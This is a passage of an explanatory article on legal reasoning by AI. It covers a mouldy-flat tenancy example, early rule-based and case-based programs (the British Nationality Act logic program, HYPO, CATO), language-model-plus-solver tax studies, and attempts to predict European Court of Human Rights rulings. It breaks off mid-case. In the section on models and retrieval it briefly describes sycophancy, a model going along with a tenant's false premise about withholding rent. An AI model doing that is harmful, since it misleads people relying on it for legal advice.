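# Legal reasoning by AI and the prospect of AI advocates

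## What separates sorting legal text from legal reasoning and advocacy

Legal artificial intelligence is software that does some of the work of lawyers, judges or people with a legal problem. By 1949 American scholars had founded a small field, jurimetrics, to apply scientific and computing methods to legal questions. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl described two machines that lawyers might one day have, one to find documents and one to answer any question across a wide field of law. American law firms commonly used the first kind by the late 1970s, but the second took much longer. For decades most working legal AI sorted text. It labelled contract clauses, picked out documents relevant to a lawsuit, or guessed from the account of a case which side had won.

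A single legal dispute, such as one over a mouldy flat, can require sorting, legal reasoning and advocacy. Sorting, or classification, means giving a text a label from a fixed set, such as "contains a termination clause" or "violation found". Legal reasoning means finding the issues in a set of facts, finding the rules, applying them, weighing precedents (earlier court decisions) for and against, and justifying a conclusion. Advocacy means choosing arguments for a client, presenting them to a decision-maker, and answering the decision-maker's questions.

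### A mouldy flat

Suppose a tenant in England rents a flat from her local council. Her agreement requires the council to "maintain the dwelling in good condition and repair". Condensation runs down the uninsulated outside walls and black mould spreads. She complains, nothing happens, and she stops paying rent. The council sues for the arrears and possession of the flat.

A classifier can go through a tenancy agreement sentence by sentence and correctly label a clause "landlord's duty to repair". This is useful to anyone who has to sort ten thousand agreements, but the label alone doesn't help a tenant get repairs made.

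Reasoning starts by finding the issues: whether the council has broken its duty, whether it had notice of the mould, and whether a tenant may respond to a breach by withholding rent. Tenants have no general right to withhold rent, as Shelter's *Tenant deducts from rent or offsets rent arrears because of disrepair* explains, and they can lose their home if they do. Even if the tenant was wrong to stop paying, she can ask the court to set off her damages against the arrears, which may reduce the debt or wipe it out. For that, according to Citizens Advice's *Offsetting rent arrears because repairs haven't been done*, she must show that the landlord broke the agreement, had notice, did nothing within a reasonable period, and so caused her loss.

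One precedent seems to rule out a breach. Estates Gazette's report of *Quick v Taff-Ely Borough Council*, a 1985 Court of Appeal decision, describes a council house so wet with condensation that woodwork rotted and the family hardly used the living room. Lord Justice Dillon accepted that the house was virtually unfit to live in during winter, but the council still won its appeal. A statute made it a term of the tenancy that the council keep the structure and exterior in repair. Dillon held that disrepair means physical damage to whatever the landlord has to repair, so undamaged metal windows were not in disrepair just because they were cold and made a room damp.

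A lawyer distinguishes a precedent by showing that it differs from the present case in a way that matters to the outcome. Here, the tenant's clause includes the words "good condition", which the duty in *Quick* lacked. The clause comes from a real case, *Welsh v Greenwich London Borough Council* (2000), reported in the Estates Gazette Law Reports. The Court of Appeal held that "good condition" added significantly to "repair" and that severe black mould put the council in breach even though the structure was sound, so Mrs Welsh kept her £9,000 in damages.

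An advocate with the same materials must choose what to argue. She could argue that *Quick* was wrong, but the Court of Appeal declined to revisit it in *Lee v Leeds City Council* (2002), and a county court judge would have to follow *Quick*. She would probably do better to concede that the structure is undamaged and rely on "good condition". But concessions are hard to withdraw. Mrs Welsh's trial counsel accepted that the condensation was not disrepair. A new barrister tried to withdraw that concession on appeal, and the court refused because the trial judge had made no findings on the point.

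Then the judge interrupts to ask whether, on counsel's reading, every council with this clause must insulate every old block it owns. The same worry arose in *Quick*, where the council put the cost of similar work on its other houses at about £9 million, and Dillon asked where the process was to stop. Counsel might reply that the council chose its own wording, that "good condition" has to add something, and that the court need only decide about mould as bad as this. The judge may respond with the landlord's argument from *Welsh* that the tenant also promised to keep the flat "in good condition", meaning clean and tidy, so the phrase must mean something else in the council's promise, namely sound structure. The Court of Appeal agreed that the contexts differed but declined to draw that conclusion. Counsel has a few seconds to see where the question leads and decide how much to concede.

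### Why sorting came first

The clauses in *Quick* and *Welsh* can both be correctly labelled "landlord's duty to repair", yet the tenant in *Quick* lost on the condensation and the tenant in *Welsh* won. Classification leaves out the reasoning that decided those cases, which is why it was easier to automate.

To build a program that sorts legal text, people agree on a list of labels and mark up hundreds or thousands of texts by hand. Developers train the program on most of these examples, then run it on the rest and count how often its labels match the human ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of test collections, including one of 913 sentences of German tenancy law, each labelled by type. A collection like this becomes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Typical scores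 are precision, the share of flagged clauses that were flagged correctly, and recall, the share of clauses needing a flag that received one. Once the labels exist, a computer can do the scoring at almost no cost, so a developer can find out within hours whether a change helped.

### What makes reasoning hard to automate and to grade

Legal reasoning is difficult partly because rules contain open-textured words, whose meaning leaves unsettled whether they cover some new case. The standard example, from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy automobile. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. On that view, a machine could at least apply the rule to cases in the core.

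Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, disputed even that. He imagined two men brought before a judge under a rule that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. A program that matches facts to the word "sleep" would fine the passenger and free the other man. Fuller suggested that a judge could do the reverse and remain faithful to the law, because everyone can see what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarizes Fuller's view as the claim that a rule's language can never determine any legal outcome by itself. Hart's penumbra is enough to create a problem for automation even without that stronger claim, because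 people seldom pay to litigate cases in the core.

English housing law raises the same problem as the park example. Alongside the duty to repair, section 9A of the *Landlord and Tenant Act 1985* makes landlords promise that a home is fit for human habitation. The test, under the heading *Implied terms as to fitness for human habitation*, lists matters such as ventilation and freedom from damp, but the result depends on whether the home is "reasonably suitable" for occupation. *Fitness for human habitation, s9A update*, by the barrister Elizabeth England, describes *Harvey v Heaver*, a July 2026 decision in which a High Court judge had an expert's moisture readings from every room and still treated fitness as a question for himself. He relied on older decisions that refer to "undue inconvenience or discomfort", or to mould that is "persistent and more than minor". Those phrases narrow the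 question but are also open-textured.

Sometimes the law has no answer yet. According to Solicitors Journal's *Harvey v Heaver*, the case was apparently the first authoritative reading of the fitness duty, more than seven years after it came into force. England notes that the judge did not decide whether a tenant must first notify the landlord that the home is unfit. If the tenant with the mouldy flat asks about that, a system would be wrong to give a confident yes or no.

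Precedents also conflict. Counsel in *Welsh* cited older decisions in which "good condition" added little to "repair", and a later one in which similar words added something. Lord Justice Robert Walker said that a ruling on one clause never decides the meaning of another, and recalled an earlier judge's remark that such questions are often "a matter of impression". In *Quick*, the county court judge had found for the tenant in a judgment that Dillon called careful.

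Missing facts cause as much difficulty as unclear law. If the plaster in the mouldy flat has crumbled, the ordinary duty to repair may apply after all, because the council in *Quick* accepted for that appeal that plaster was part of the structure. The tenant's heating also matters. The landlord in *Harvey* blamed the family's "lifestyle choices", such as drying clothes indoors. Gatehouse Chambers' *Harvey v Heaver [2026] EWHC 1671 (KB), 3 July 2026* (2026) explains that this defence works only where the tenant's own breach is the whole or main cause. A tenant who describes her problem to a chatbot is unlikely to mention plaster. Hu and colleagues point out that people often give vague or incomplete descriptions, so a system has to notice what is missing.

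The same difficulties affect grading. Two good lawyers could write the tenant different defences, neither matching a model answer word for word. Automatic scores that count overlapping words are a poor measure because, as Hu and colleagues warn, small differences in wording can carry large differences in legal meaning. "Repair" and "good condition and repair" would count as similar under such a score. A system can also reach the right result by bad reasoning, which checking only the result will miss. Using one AI system to mark another is cheaper than hiring lawyers, but a marker that is weak at legal reasoning may pass unsound work.

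The survey's preferred remedy is a detailed grading list that experts write for each task. In the tenant's case, the list might require the answer to identify the notice issue, address *Quick* and warn her about withholding rent. Evaluators can then report an all-pass score, the share of tasks in which the answer meets every criterion. This measure is harsh, but a tenant whose defence gets nineteen points right and overlooks *Quick* could still lose her flat.

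### Sorting legal tasks by how easily people can check them

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) builds a taxonomy of legal AI around this problem. Information processing covers summarising, translating, redacting, searching and labelling. Tasks involving creativity, reasoning or judgment include drafting court filings and mediating disputes. Prediction covers forecasting court rulings and whether a defendant will reoffend. In the mouldy flat example, finding *Quick* is information processing, distinguishing it is reasoning, and estimating the odds at trial is prediction.

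A task is easier to check when it has a clear correct answer and the system has access to the facts on which that answer depends. Information processing usually meets both conditions. If a tool sorts requests for help by area of law, lawyers can label the same requests and compare the results. A court filing has no single correct form, since reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A forecast of a case's outcome can eventually be checked against the result, but much of what determines that result is not in the file, such as how the judge reads the arguments.

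"Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Applications" argues that the tasks which would change the legal profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and so attract the most over-optimism. It cites a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. In many of the others, the program worked from the text of the final judgment, including the verdict, which makes the task a kind of classification. On information processing, the paper recalls a 2011 *New York Times* headline about cheap software replacing armies of expensive lawyers; by 2024 the number of lawyers in the United States had risen by eight percent.

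Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry. Redaction can look mechanical, but opposing parties sometimes fight in court over how much to black out. Some work that bears on judgment is also easy to check once it is narrow enough. The US Social Security Administration, for example, uses a simple tool that can flag a benefits denial that never addresses a medical condition the applicant raised. The tool needs only the claim and the decision, and anyone can confirm the omission. The paper's remarks on what AI could do in early 2024 are dated, but its point about checking has held up better, because a more capable system does not make a strategic choice any easier to mark right or wrong.

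*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes legal services as goods whose quality is hard to judge even with hindsight, because an outcome reflects many small decisions. If the tenant loses, she may never find out whether she lost because of a weak case or poor representation.

### Models, retrieval and agents

Most systems now attempting this work use a large language model (a "model" for short), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. It writes its answers one fragment at a time, each depending on what came before.

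That basic process does not include looking up cases, so a model can hallucinate, or state something false as fact, such as a case that does not exist or a holding that a real case does not contain. Kapoor and colleagues note that training on accurate legal documents does not guarantee accurate output. Sycophancy, a separate fault, is a model's tendency to go along with what the user says, including a false premise in a question. If the tenant asks how many months' rent she is entitled to withhold, a sycophantic answer gives a number without addressing whether she is entitled to withhold any.

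The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval, which means fetching documents from a database and giving them to a model to base its answer on. A search might find *Quick* and *Welsh*, and the software would put the relevant passages in the prompt with the tenant's question. This can still fail if the search misses a case or the model misreads one.

An agent is a model that completes a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files and code. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose what to do next. Given the tenant's papers, an agent could read the agreement, search for cases on mould, draft a defence, check each citation against the database and revise the draft.

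### What a lawyer adds

Before any of this analysis, a lawyer would ask the tenant questions she hadn't thought to raise, such as whether she receives housing benefit and whether she wants to stay in the flat at all. Shelter describes a procedure that lets tenants pay for repairs themselves and deduct the cost from later rent, after fair warning and three estimates, but council tenants on housing benefit cannot use it. Curl and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, the results clients care about. The tenant wants a dry home, and a well-drafted defence is useful to her only if it helps her get one. The defence also has to beat what is filed by the council's lawyers, who may have the same software.

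Advice includes telling clients what they would rather not hear, such as, in this case, that she should start paying rent again. Clients speak freely partly because their lawyer must keep their confidences. The lawyer also owes duties to the court. An English advocate must put *Quick* before the judge even if the council's side has overlooked it. Self-represented litigants (also called "pro se" litigants in American courts) conduct their cases without a lawyer and so go without this help. Software that tries to provide it can conflict with rules against the unauthorized practice of law, which means providing legal services reserved for licensed people without a licence.

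## Two early programs that reasoned step by step: the British Nationality Act program and HYPO

Programs could apply legal rules and construct arguments from precedents decades before language models existed. Most of these programs were expert systems, in which people wrote specialist knowledge down as explicit rules or cases and a separate general-purpose program drew conclusions from it. A group at Imperial College London built one in 1983 that worked out whether someone was a British citizen. A few years later HYPO, at the University of Massachusetts, generated arguments for both sides of trade secret disputes. Both programs gave reasons that a lawyer could follow and depended on people doing much of the legal work beforehand.

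### Citizenship by birth as an if-then rule

The British Nationality Act 1981 suited an experiment because it was fairly self-contained and still so new that no court decisions complicated it. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The team used Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules. The programmer states the conditions for a conclusion, and Prolog searches for a way to satisfy them.

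Under section 1(1), anyone born in the United Kingdom once the Act was in force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The Act came into force on 1 January 1983. Slightly simplified, the translation looks like this:

```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1)
    if X was born in the UK on D
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
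    and P is a parent of X
    and P qualifies on D

P qualifies on D if P is a British citizen on D
P qualifies on D if P is settled in the UK on D
```

The "or" in the statute has become two separate rules, and Prolog tries each in turn.

The sample query in the 1986 paper is whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from the question, finding a rule whose conclusion would settle it and then trying to establish each of the rule's conditions. It prompts the user for anything the rules cannot supply. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William. The program then needs William's status when Peter was born, so it turns to a rule for people who were alive when the Act took effect. William qualifies because on 31 December 1982 he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, an older status, and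 had the right to live in the UK. After checking that Peter is alive and has not renounced or lost his citizenship, the program answers yes, under section 1(1).

At any prompt the user can type "why" to see which rule requires the answer, and at the end "how" to see the chain of rules behind the conclusion. This chain provides a justification that a classifier's label lacks. But one prompt requires knowing whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which is itself a legal question that Sergot and colleagues expected a human expert or a second program to answer.

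### Where the rules stop

Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions. The Imperial group handled most exceptions with a convention called negation as failure, in which the program assumes that an exception does not apply if it cannot prove that it does. This is sensible when the Act lists every exception and the user has supplied all the facts.

The convention gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either parent qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does, takes the contrary as shown, and refuses citizenship, which is the reverse of what the Act provides. Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule so that the program looks for evidence against the child only once both parents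 have been identified. They also noticed that if the parents turn up years later and neither qualified, the program must withdraw its conclusion, but the Act has no provision for taking away the child's citizenship on that ground.

Some of the Act's conditions, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", are undefined and require judgment that the program's rules cannot supply. The program could assume that such a condition was met and give a qualified answer, for instance that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. It dealt with official discretion in a similar way. Where the Home Secretary may extend a twelve-month limit to six years, the group wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the added condition that the Home Secretary decides to do so. Both solutions make the unresolved question explicit but leave the user to answer it. In the mouldy flat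 example, a program like this would report that the tenant wins if the flat is not in "good condition", but whether it is in good condition is the question the parties dispute.

The translation also had to change repeatedly as Sadri worked through the Act. One section made a man the father only of his legitimate children, while another let a child become legitimate when the parents later married. "Is a parent of" therefore had to become "is a parent of on a given date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to be revised. The group admitted that, with hundreds of rules in place, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change was easy or required a major reorganisation.

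The version that ran in December 1983 had about 150 rules, and the group estimated that a complete translation would need about 500. The group never intended to build a finished product. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022) classes the system as a proof of concept, and Sergot and colleagues stated explicitly that they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Their method still spread, and Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, describes the project as the best known of a series, most of them European.

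### HYPO: arguing from precedents

Trade secret law protects valuable business information against people who obtain it improperly or use it in breach of confidence. In a dispute, some facts often favor one side and some the other, and no rule fixes how much each one counts. Ashley attended Harvard Law School and practiced law on Wall Street before he took up computer science. He wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), on a program that argued from earlier decisions rather than from rules.

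Everyday similarity is a poor guide to which decisions are relevant. In one famous line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car, because all were dangerous but did not look it. HYPO therefore compares cases along dimensions. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) gives the example of how many outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret. Each dimension has conditions for applying to a case, a fact to measure, and a direction. In this example, the plaintiff's case gets weaker as the number of outsiders rises. According to Bench-Capon's *HYPO's Legacy*, the full system had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Some dimensions were scales, while others, such as whether the plaintiff revealed the secret to the defendant during negotiations, were yes or no.

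Suppose a paint maker, Marlow, sues a rival, Finch, for copying a quick-drying formula. Marlow had shown the formula to 40 outsiders and also disclosed it to Finch during failed merger talks. Copying it saved Finch two years of development. The library holds three invented precedents.

| Case | Winner | Outsiders told | Told defendant in negotiations | Development time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
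| Marlow v Finch | undecided | 40 | yes | 2 years |
| Ash | plaintiff | 5 | does not apply | 2 years |
| Birch | plaintiff | 300 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Cedar | defendant | 40 | yes | does not apply |

HYPO ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the current dispute every dimension that the second does, and at least one more. *Ash* shares outsiders and time saved, *Cedar* shares outsiders and negotiations, and *Birch* shares only outsiders. *Ash* and *Cedar* both rank above *Birch*, but neither ranks above the other, because each shares a dimension that the other does not. The argument then has three steps.

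1. Marlow cites *Ash*. The plaintiff there had also told outsiders, the defendant had also saved two years, and the plaintiff won.
2. Finch distinguishes *Ash*: that plaintiff told only 5 people, not 40, and never disclosed the secret in negotiations. Finch then cites *Cedar* as a counterexample, since it is just as close to the dispute and the defendant won.
3. Marlow replies that *Cedar* is different because the defendant there saved no development time. As for the 40 outsiders, the plaintiff in *Birch* told 300 and still won, so telling outsiders is not fatal.

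HYPO stops there, without deciding the outcome. Ashley and Rissland held that this kind of reasoning seldom has one right answer, so the program's purpose was to set out the competing justifications.

They demonstrated HYPO on a real dispute, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*, over a power pack for automatic doors. For the defendant, HYPO cited *Midland-Ross*, in which a plaintiff who had told outsiders its secret lost. For the plaintiff, it responded that *Midland-Ross* involved 100 outsiders, far more than Crown had told, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won after telling 6,000. For the defendant, it then replied that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret. HYPO could also change the facts to test the argument. If Crown's outsiders had agreed to secrecy too, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and the plaintiff's position would be much stronger. The judge in the real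 case had also relied on *Midland-Ross*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is only one match and the dispute was already in HYPO's library.

Bench-Capon observes that oral argument in the US Supreme Court has a similar three-step structure, but is a dialogue with the justices. HYPO could choose and present arguments for a client, which is part of advocacy, but it could not take questions from a judge.

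Ashley then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with 26 factors, typical fact patterns that are either present or absent and always favour the same side. For example, "plaintiff adopted security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "information could be learned by reverse engineering" favours the defendant. Factors are easier to compare than dimensions but lose detail. Telling 5 outsiders and telling 40 count as the same factor, so Finch could no longer distinguish *Ash* by the number of outsiders told. CATO also linked factors to the broader concerns they support. Suppose the plaintiff who won a precedent had security measures, while the current plaintiff had none but made outsiders promise confidentiality. Both facts bear on whether the owner tried to keep the secret, so the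 current plaintiff can downplay the difference. If nothing in the current case plays the same role, the defendant can emphasise the difference.

### Why the libraries stayed small

Expert systems in other fields had to extract knowledge from specialists who could not always put it into words. Sergot and colleagues thought that law largely avoided this problem because its rules and decisions are already written down, but someone still had to translate the text into logic. Translating a single Act took weeks, and there was more work whenever Parliament amended it. For precedents, a trained reader had to read each judgment and decide which dimensions or factors it contained. HYPO's 33 cases grew to 148 in CATO, still a tiny fraction of the case law even in one narrow field.

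A larger case library would not have settled every dispute either. CATO has 13 factors favouring each side, so each side can have 2^13, or 8,192, combinations. Pairing every plaintiff combination with every defendant combination gives about 67 million possible contests. Deciding one contest can settle others, because adding a factor can only help the side it favours, but Bench-Capon doubts that courts have decided enough cases in all of history to settle the rest.

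The Pittsburgh group tried to automate the reading of cases. One of its later programs, IBP, predicted the winner in about 91 percent of trade secret cases when people had marked the factors. When another program, SMILE, found the factors in case summaries instead, the two programs' combined accuracy was closer to 70 percent. Most of the drop came from errors in extracting facts from ordinary prose, which language models now do far better.

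### Language models that write the rules

Hand-written legal logic has stayed in use. Companies build it into consumer tax software, and researchers have encoded the French tax code. The newer idea is to have a language model encode the law and leave the deduction to a solver, a program that applies formal rules exactly.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried this on 100 invented households, calculating each one's US federal tax to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods. In the first, the model read the statute and the facts and answered directly. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, which the solver ran. In the third, people had already encoded the statute, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar worked cases as a guide. They tested models from several developers;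 the table shows the results for OpenAI's models, all from 2025.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, own Prolog | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-encoded statute | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, own Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, hand-encoded statute | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, own Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
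| GPT-5, hand-encoded statute | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Writing Prolog from scratch gave o3 more correct answers and GPT-5 fewer. It reduced wrong answers for all three models, though, because a program that failed to run counted as no answer. A taxpayer who gets no answer can still go to an accountant. All three did best with the hand-encoded statute, so the old work of encoding statutes by hand could still be very valuable. But DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 74 right when it answered directly and only 40 with the hand-encoded statute. The test also favoured logic programs, because its creators had edited the nine sections of tax law to remove ambiguity, which leaves out the open-textured words that cause most trouble in court.

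*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) took away the hand-encoded rules and added airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The best model tested got 44 percent of the hardest tax calculations right. On baggage fees, o3 got 91 percent right when it wrote Prolog after seeing examples, and 38 percent when it answered directly. The hard tax set has only 35 problems, and the models date from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The kinds of error are more informative. When OpenAI's leading models failed a housing question on every attempt, they had applied the wrong rule in more than 90 percent of cases. In the tax calculations, they more often had the right rule but the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. A solver catches neither mistake, because it only applies the rules it is given to the facts it is given.

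That limit also applies to more elaborate designs. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) presents a system for Chinese criminal law in which one agent acts as prosecutor, looking for aggravating facts, and another as defence counsel, looking for mitigation and doubt. Software turns their findings into formulas, and a solver checks these against encoded articles of the criminal code. In LexGuard, a similar system from *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), the solver picks out the claims that cannot all be true, and the process repeats until a statute fits or none is left. LexGuard's choice of statute follows strictly from the formulas, but a model still has to get the facts right. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) adds an earlier check. Before a model turns a traffic rule into Prolog, it must describe in plain language the situation the rule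 covers, so a person has a chance to spot a misreading.

Researchers have also combined language models with ideas from the HYPO tradition. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had one model write thousands of short trade secret stories, each expressing one of CATO's factors, and had other models check the labels. A human audit agreed with 217 of 220 labels. Zhang and Ashley then showed that a simple classifier could identify a story's factor from the internal activity of three small models as they processed it. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal idea behind the wording. Real judgments are also much longer than these two- to four-sentence stories and usually mix several factors.

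Models had more trouble comparing cases. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two cases already reduced to lists of four factors each. The models were highly accurate at listing the distinctions between the cases. They scored between 65 and 92 percent when judging whether one distinction could be emphasised or downplayed. When they had to find every distinction that one side could emphasise and the other could not downplay, scores fell to between 11 and 34 percent, and the models generally spent more reasoning on the answers they got wrong. An answer missing one factor counted as a failure, and the answer key came from CATO-style rules, not from lawyers' opinions. The low scores therefore measure how well these models carried out a fixed procedure of several steps, which a rule-based program can do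 without error once it has the factors.

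## The European Court of Human Rights: predicting a ruling and giving reasons for it

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a member state of the Council of Europe has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. For each article of the Convention at issue, its judges find either a violation or no violation. Their published judgments follow a fixed order: procedure, facts, law, result. A large collection of similar documents with yes-or-no outcomes is ideal material for a classifier, and researchers have spent a decade testing whether software can predict the court's rulings. A program can predict a ruling without giving any reasons, whereas HYPO produced arguments for both sides of a dispute and did not name a winner.

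### Counting phrases in 584 judgments

The best-known early attempt to predict the court's rulings is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016). They collected 584 judgments on three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which cover torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of the judgments, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

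The program counted how often each judgment used the 2,000 most common word sequences, from single words to runs of four, without interpreting the sentences. Aletras and colleagues also grouped sequences that tend to appear in similar contexts into topics, so that a judgment could score highly on, say, prison conditions. A standard classifier called a support vector machine then learned a weight for each count. For a new judgment, it multiplied the counts by their weights, added up the results, and predicted a violation if the total passed a threshold. Aletras and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the judgments and tested it on the rest, repeating the process until every judgment had been used for testing. The best combination of features predicted the outcome correctly in about 79 percent of cases.

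The program gives a phrase a heavy weight if it tends to appear in cases where the court found a violation, whether or not the phrase has any legal bearing on the violation. Some complaints, such as those about overcrowded prisons, recur against particular countries. The name of a country could therefore push the total towards "violation" regardless of the conditions in the applicant's cell.

### Facts written after the decision

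The main objection to the 79 percent accuracy is that the text came from the court's own judgments. Aletras and colleagues wanted to predict how the court would rule on a new complaint, but they had no collection of complaints as applicants file them, so they used the judgments instead, leaving out the part that announces the result. The court wrote the rest knowing the result, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that it might have tailored its account of the facts to fit.

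*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) gives examples of how this can happen. When a case turns on whether a state did enough to protect someone, the court can highlight the authorities' failures if it is going to find a violation, or their efforts if it is not. It may also select facts to show that a case resembles or differs from an earlier one. A classifier can learn to detect this emphasis, which an applicant's lawyer would not have had before the ruling.

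Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separated three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction:

- Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, with the verdict still in it.
- Outcome-based judgment categorisation means sorting judgments by their result, using text published with the judgment but with the verdict removed.
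- Outcome forecasting means working out the result from documents that existed before the court decided.

Aletras and colleagues had done categorisation. That is useful for organising a database of old cases, but it doesn't give an applicant her chances.

Accuracy falls as the task gets closer to forecasting. In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling tested a similar classifier on cases under nine articles of the Convention and averaged 75 percent accuracy. When they trained it on older judgments and tested it on later ones, the average dropped to between 58 and 68 percent, depending on the periods. Those tests still relied on text from the judgments. In 2021 Medvedeva and other colleagues instead used the summaries that the court publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint, usually years before it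 rules. They found forecasting from these summaries much harder than classifying finished judgments.

The 2020 paper also shows that a classifier's accuracy can come from information that has no bearing on whether a state broke the Convention. A classifier given only the judges' surnames was right 65 percent of the time, about as often as the one trained on older judgments to predict newer ones.

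### GPT-5.4 and freedom of expression

Researchers can at least ask a language model to explain its answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on 30 of the court's judgments on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. All the judgments dated from April 2025 or later. For each case, the model received the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the precedents that the court had cited, by application number only. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words, cite paragraphs and precedents in support, and predict the result.

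The court assesses Article 10 cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served an aim the Convention permits, such as preventing crime, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society", which mostly depends on whether it was proportionate. Raina and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told the model to apply the court's standards without specifying a method. The second set out the four steps, as written by a legal expert. The third had the model derive a method from the court's own guide to Article 10 and then apply that method.

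Three senior law students, who had the court's own reasoning for reference, graded the answers on 22 of the cases. They scored how comprehensive each step was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. Three other models graded the answers using the same criteria.

| Prompt | Correct results, of 22 | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
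| No method given | 18 | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's four steps | 17 | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Method from the guide | 17 | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always answer "violation" | 17 | – | – | – |

An accuracy of around 80 percent means much less here than the similar figure from 2016, because the court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases. A program that always answered "violation" would have matched GPT-5.4's accuracy with two of the prompts and got one fewer case right than it did with the other. Better reasoning did not bring better predictions. Answers with the right result scored 4.27 for comprehensiveness on average, and answers with the wrong one scored 4.20. Since the court found no violation in only five cases, the sample is too small to rule out a modest link between reasoning and accuracy.

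The task that Raina and colleagues call forecasting is categorisation in Medvedeva's terms, because the facts still came from the finished judgment and the list of precedents came from the court's own reasoning. About half of the 30 judgments were also old enough to have been in the model's training data. The source of the inputs and the possible overlap with training data should both have made the task easier.

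The last step of the expert's prompt, at least as the paper prints it, is backwards. It tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary in a democratic society. In the one case where the paper prints the model's full answer, GPT-5.4 instead applied the correct test, finding the interference unnecessary and predicting a violation. It had evidently learned the doctrine well enough to override the instruction, and it went through nearly all of the four steps even when given no method.

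### A prisoner's physiotherapy exercises

That case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, shows where the reasoning went wrong. Tergek was in prison for membership of an organisation that Turkey classes as terrorist. He had injured his ankle and was taking a distance-learning course in real-estate management. His sister and his wife posted him two sets of pages printed from the internet which, he said, covered physiotherapy exercises and his coursework. The prison withheld both. A judge ordered the prison to release the first set, which reached him a year late, but he never received the second.

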